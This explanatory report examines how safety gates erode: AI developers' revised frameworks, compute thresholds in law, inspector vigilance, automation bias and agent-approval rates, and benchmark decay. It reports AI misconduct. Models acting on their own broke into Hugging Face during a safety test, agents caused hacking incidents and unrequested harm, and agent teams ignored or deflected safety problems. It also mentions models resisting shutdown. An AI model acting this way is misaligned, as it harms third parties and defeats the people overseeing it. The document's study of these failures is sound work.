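The FAA also took back Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates, which each new aircraft needs before an airline can fly it. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing lost it for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Airways points out that issuing these certificates is separate from approving the design, which is where the MCAS failure lay.

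Issuing certificates itself did not guarantee that the FAA would catch a badly built aircraft. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years by then, but the aircraft had left the factory a few months earlier without the bolts that should have held the panel. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* recounts that the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the accident.

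The FAA took more care in returning this power than is usual in decisions of this kind. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025), which allowed a comparison that could show whether Boeing's staff were more lenient. After eight months the findings were comparable, and the FAA gave Boeing back full authority over MAX and 787 certificates from 20 July 2026, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

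The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's in those months. But Boeing's staff knew that the regulator was comparing the two groups, and they might behave differently in five years. Two groups of inspectors can also agree because both overlook the same thing, as both would have if neither looked behind the door panel.

### How AI developers have revised their gates

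AI developers began setting their own approval gates in 2023. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. These promises are mostly voluntary, and developers can rewrite their own.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers nine versions, from September 2023 to July 2026. Anthropic still listed the ninth, version 3.4, as current in December. PC Gamer quotes the stopping rule in the original version, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

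Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the testing. Staff would now argue in each case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the risk requires. The policy also lengthened the interval between rounds of comprehensive testing from three months to six. Anthropic explained that this would prevent rushed work, which is a sensible reason, but it was also relaxing a deadline that it had missed by three days in its latest round, as it disclosed at the time.

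In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements, which no longer included protecting models against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that it is the only developer that has such a model or will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protections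 are weaker than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that worries many people most. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November the company judged that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic based this judgment on "what we expect from future models", though it believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model was still below the threshold. Under the earlier policy, crossing such a threshold obliged the company to upgrade its safeguards. Crossing one now leads to publicly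 stated plans and, in some cases, outside review, but any obligation to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards and consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company also moved political persuasion out of the framework and left it to its terms of service. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for reducing them.

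*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to models that act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework since first publishing it in May 2024. In September 2025 it added the risk that a model might resist being shut down, and a category for what it calls harmful manipulation (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1, in April 2026, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this version as an improvement overall, but calls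 its new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tests fixed in advance; testing every three months |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
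| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Risks from misaligned models used inside the company | "Medium risk" limit on release; persuasion |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection against sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Manipulation; resistance to shutdown | – |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Promise to hold back regardless of rivals |
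| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Security standard against misuse | – |

### Learning from evidence or giving way to competition?

Neither learning about the risks nor competition explains the changes at all three companies. Within five months, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. If both were simply learning about the risks, they would be expected to learn similar things. If competition explained everything, Google DeepMind should have loosened its framework too, since it faces the same competition.

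Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 in unusual detail, and some of them are empirical findings. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

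This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but it does little to justify dropping the promise attached to it. Anthropic had already dealt with it once by applying the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them. But it expected this approach to become impractical at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

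The argument about rivals is a forecast that if a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace, the careful one will lose its influence, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Staff at several developers accept the premise. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition in July 2026 for an international system to slow AI development, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no single company was in a position to slow down alone.

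The forecast may be right, but it was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without any condition about rivals. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, treats the change as the abandonment of commitments and examines how far the company broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks that such specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, weigh the honesty of admitting what one company can't do alone against the risk that others will now weaken their own promises.

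Public goals can work. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways round its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A company that sets its own goals has the same reason as a Soviet factory manager to choose ones it can reach, but this goal was a research problem that Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of solving.

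The developers' actions later in 2026 complicate the charge of retreat. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its models had caused a security incident, and an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking. That month, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

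In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

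So a developer that had dropped its promise to pause still paused, even though pausing set it back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is evidence that the frameworks still had a practical effect. But a company can end a pause whenever it likes if no rule requires it.

The changes to testing methods look mostly like learning, while the changes to release limits and pauses owe a good deal to competition, which is Anthropic's own explanation for its changes. Almost every change from version 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is a clarification or a small adjustment, and some are stricter. Readers who look only at these changes will find little to object to, because version 3.0 had already dropped the promise to hold back. The shuttle example is a reason to compare each new version with those from before February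 2026 as well.

### The gate moves, or the danger does

Much outside testing happens just before a developer releases a model to the public. That made sense when the main danger was what users would do with the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No release gate could have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

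OpenAI already monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended the monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That added cost helps explain why approval gates tend to stay where they are.

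Some outside testers now get days with a new model before release, where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Several testers often share one connection with a cap on its use, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, attributed this to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios.

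A short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety than a long one. Suppose a team needs ten days on average to find a particular dangerous flaw, and has the same chance of finding it on each day it is still looking. If the flaw exists, the team has an 86% chance of finding it in 20 days and a 26% chance in three. If the team never raises a false alarm, finding nothing after 20 days multiplies the odds that the flaw is absent by 7.4, while finding nothing after three days multiplies them by only 1.35. In both cases, the developer can truthfully announce that independent experts tested the model and did not find the flaw.

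Axios relies on what some testers said, and nobody seems to have published figures on how long testing lasts across companies and years. Testing arrangements are also changing. Anthropic has begun to work with outsiders who have access much like an employee's, whom Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would not have to start from nothing a few days before a release.

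### Numbers in the law

Legislators have tried to avoid loose gates by writing a numerical threshold into the law. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

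Compute has advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model can do. It also leaves little room for argument, unlike the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had to reword twice in four months. And because more compute tends to produce more capable models, it works as a rough filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

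But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's policy uses a similar figure, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, as an example. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A few weeks later, it would fall below the European threshold as well, so neither threshold would cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

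The same training-compute threshold can also become too strict. As hardware gets cheaper and training runs get larger, more models cross it, including ones considered ordinary by then. Regulators could end up with a long list of harmless models and no record of a small, efficient and dangerous one. The threshold also leaves out the computing a model does later, when it works on a user's problem, and some models perform much better when they can think for longer.

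Anthropic's earlier policies partly corrected for this. Version 2.0 called for new testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as if they were extra operations. This keeps the threshold up to date, but it depends on an estimate of those gains, which Anthropic made itself.

These thresholds differ in whether they are still in force and who can change them. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the threshold had become outdated. The European rules for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission change the number without a new law. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though only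 the legislature can adopt them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

The US government has since tried a different kind of threshold. An order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before sharing them with other trusted partners. A threshold based on what models can do should stay useful longer than one based on operations, because officials can replace the tests as models improve. But officials could also make the tests easier, and outsiders couldn't tell because the process is classified.

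## What happens to human reviewers over time?

A human reviewer can become more lenient without any change to the written procedure. This is harder to detect than a loosened threshold, which anyone can find by comparing the old version with the new one. The reviewer still looks at every case and signs every form, but catches fewer unsafe cases. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines.

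### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped forward once a second. People watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever the pointer made an occasional double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. After that the figure rose only slightly, to 28%, so most of the decline happened within the first hour. The decline largely disappeared when he told people after each signal whether they had caught it. Few real reviewers get that information. A radar operator who misses a submarine, for example, usually never finds out.

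People also miss more when there is little to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one in ten did, they missed 16%, and when one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Volunteers who rarely saw a tool learned to expect none, so they gave up searching sooner.

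This low-prevalence effect also occurs among experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the routine workload of a breast screening clinic, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

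So reviewers tend to get worse as the things they review get better, though fewer faults can still get through overall. Suppose a factory cuts its share of faulty parts from one in ten to one in a hundred, and its inspector's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment. Out of every 1,000 parts, the inspector now misses three faulty ones instead of 16, but also catches only seven instead of 84. Nearly all of the safety now comes from the factory making fewer faulty parts. If its standards slip again, the inspector may go on searching for a while as if faults were rare.

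### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that could harm the patient, and doctors can override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research on these alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

But a doctor may have good reason to override an alert, for example because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate, but the share of appropriate overrides varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode warnings about allergies and warnings about patients with weak kidneys at similar rates (77% and 78%), yet 92% of the allergy overrides were judged appropriate, compared with only 12%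 of the kidney overrides.

Judging by override rates alone, doctors would have seemed to handle the two kinds of alert equally well. They may have dismissed the kidney warnings because so many other alerts were pointless. If so, removing useless alerts would do more good than telling doctors to pay attention.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers who work with a computer can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

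Teaching people about the problem may not solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez also notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies than the evidence of benefit. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those who worked without it.

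Results can improve overall despite automation bias, because the machine's good suggestions can outweigh its bad ones. The bias is a much bigger problem when the human is there to catch the machine's mistakes. A radiologist who follows a good AI system most of the time is a poor check on it, even if they diagnose patients well.

### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

Catching a machine's mistakes also requires the ability to do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) tested whether that ability fades. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both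 with and without it.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

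The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for both. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients may have differed in other ways, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

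In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Another possible cause is a heavier workload, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 (with and without AI) in the second, even though it left out the first 100 at each clinic after the software arrived.

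The fall was also limited to the less dangerous growths. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and slightly more cancers in the second. These results don't show harm, but there were too few cases to rule it out.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which are easier to record than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory test.

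| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about two years of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

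The two studies, which share an author (Yuichi Mori), measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. Many hospitals will be closer to the Polish situation, because they will keep the software and need doctors who can notice when it misses something.

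In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend more effort on exposing every part of the bowel and deciding what to remove. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. A hospital that records only the combined result could see that result improve for years while its doctors get worse at working without the AI. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems fair.

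### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers who use AI agents now do a lot of reviewing. Anthropic's Claude Code lets an agent write and run code on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

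Many users also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder), and experienced users in over 40% (Blockchain News). The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. By June 2026, a quarter of sessions started with all approval prompts turned off.

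Experienced users do still watch the agent, though. They interrupted it in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Someone who lets an agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may oversee it better than someone who clicks "approve" every 30 seconds. But users can only interrupt an agent after it has started, which is too late if it has already deleted a database.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

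A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be inattentive, or may be working with an agent that is nearly always right. The approval rate can't distinguish the two. In this invented example, two users each review 1,000 commands:

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that the user should refuse | 30 | 100 |
| Of these, refused | 29 | 14 |
| Harmless commands refused | 1 | 16 |
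| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad commands approved | 1 | 86 |

Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were bad, so Anthropic planted bad commands in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

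This is strong evidence of inattention, and the fall within a session closely resembles the one Mackworth found. Part of the fall could arise because people who click quickly get through more requests and are probably less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files.

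Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too. It published these figures when it made "auto mode" the default, in which a second AI system, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. That system blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the rival coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak also say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, but they too are introducing an automatic alternative.

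The comparison is with the average user, and a careful user might do better than the automatic reviewer. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's automatic reviewer let 17% through. Anthropic conceded that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks and approves every action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

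The same users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Perhaps people read a plan because it is short, rare and about what they want, while the hundredth command of the day is none of these. Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may reject them over matters of taste. A company that can't run an experiment could ask a second person to examine a sample of approved commands slowly, or check whether users refuse risky commands more often than harmless ones. If users refuse both equally rarely, they probably aren't reading them. (Planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did, is the most direct method.)

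### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Many laws rely on a person to catch a machine's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents about how officials should oversee algorithms, such as those that estimate for a judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement. Canada's rules for high-risk systems require a human to make the final decision, and a Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use facial recognition.

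Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can do harm by making it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that often wrongly accuses claimants of fraud. Critics object, and the agency promises that an official will review every accusation. This seems to answer the objection, so the agency buys the software. If the official approves nearly every accusation, the review gives claimants little protection, and when a scandal breaks, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

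Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Green doesn't want governments to remove the humans and trust the algorithms.

The evidence for the first criticism is stronger than for the second. Experiments can show that people miss errors, but to show that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, one would have to know which systems governments would have rejected without them. "Reliably" is also a high standard. Removing a reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands makes things worse unless something better replaces them. The harm arises when people believe the reviewer catches nearly all dangerous commands and therefore accept a more dangerous system.

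Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to intervene, a good understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A tired programmer on the fiftieth prompt has the power to intervene and perhaps the right intentions, but lacks the other two. Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes institutions to oversee them in turn. Neither really contradicts Green, since both require more than putting a person in front of a screen. The Swedish breast screening trial is close to what Green asks for, because researchers tested the radiologists and the AI together before anyone relied on the combination.

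Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers oppose rules requiring human approval for every action, because they think such rules would create friction without making anyone safer. This view fits the tester experiment, but Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in opposing such rules. The researchers' objection also leaves open what a regulator should require instead.

### What Article 14 requires

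Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the most important rule of this kind. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help to run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

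The article also mentions automation bias by name and says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the physicians in Sánchez's review had training in AI literacy and followed bad advice anyway. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could therefore provide a stop button, a manual and a training course, and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

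These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products (Data Protection Report, 2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and says the delay allows time to finish the technical standards. Those standards could still require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

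### Reducing review on purpose

Officials can also plan for less human review instead of letting it fade. In October 2026, the US state of Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Oversight loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them, and later they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor.

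Everyone involved can see how much review takes place at each stage. A regulator who knows that doctors check only a weekly sample will not assume they check every patient. With Claude Code, by contrast, the official procedure throughout a session was for the user to approve each action, even as the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from 17% to 5%.

The early stages still provide less evidence than they seem to. If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. If they find none among the first 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. But these limits assume that the physicians catch every harmful prescription. If they catch only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. And if the AI is good, harmful prescriptions will be rare, and people are most likely to miss what they're looking for when it is rare.

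The stages of Utah's planned reduction in physician review are based on the number of patients. How well the plan works therefore also depends heavily on what Utah does when a physician finds an error, including whether it is willing to reverse the reduction.

### When reviewers rely on each other

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because people who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and they miss them independently, only 9% of errors will get past both. But if each checks less carefully and misses 55%, about 30% will get past both, which is as many as would get past one reviewer working alone.

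People feel less responsible for acting when they think others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too.

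AI agents in teams can behave similarly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

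The single agents mostly put safety first. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for the two weakest. Review by other agents, whether specialists, fellow programmers or the manager, did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

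The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The next table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across the models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for these differences in testing, noticing and fixing:

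| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The written specification didn't make agents test more or find more problems, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the written specification was the most reliable.

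The explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams again did worse, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at three points. All the models came from Anthropic.

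For human reviewers, the nearest equivalent to the safety lead is a named person who is accountable for the whole result and can stop the work. QinetiQ, the adviser on the Nimrod, had the authority to object, but it signed after two other organisations had handled the reports. Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a match "separately" also helps, as long as neither sees the other's answer before answering.

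## How do AI safety benchmarks lose their value?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so AI developers can use one to avoid depending on tired or deferential reviewers. But a benchmark can lose its value as its questions spread online, developers learn what raises the score, and models improve until most of them get nearly perfect scores. This can happen even if no model can tell a test from ordinary use.

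### The history of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming test released in 2023, is one of the best-documented cases. Its tasks come from problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and nothing else has broken.

Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and many task descriptions were vague. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers for each, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported the score when they announced new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so the results could affect safety decisions as well as sales.

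OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.

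Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks accounted for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in half a year.

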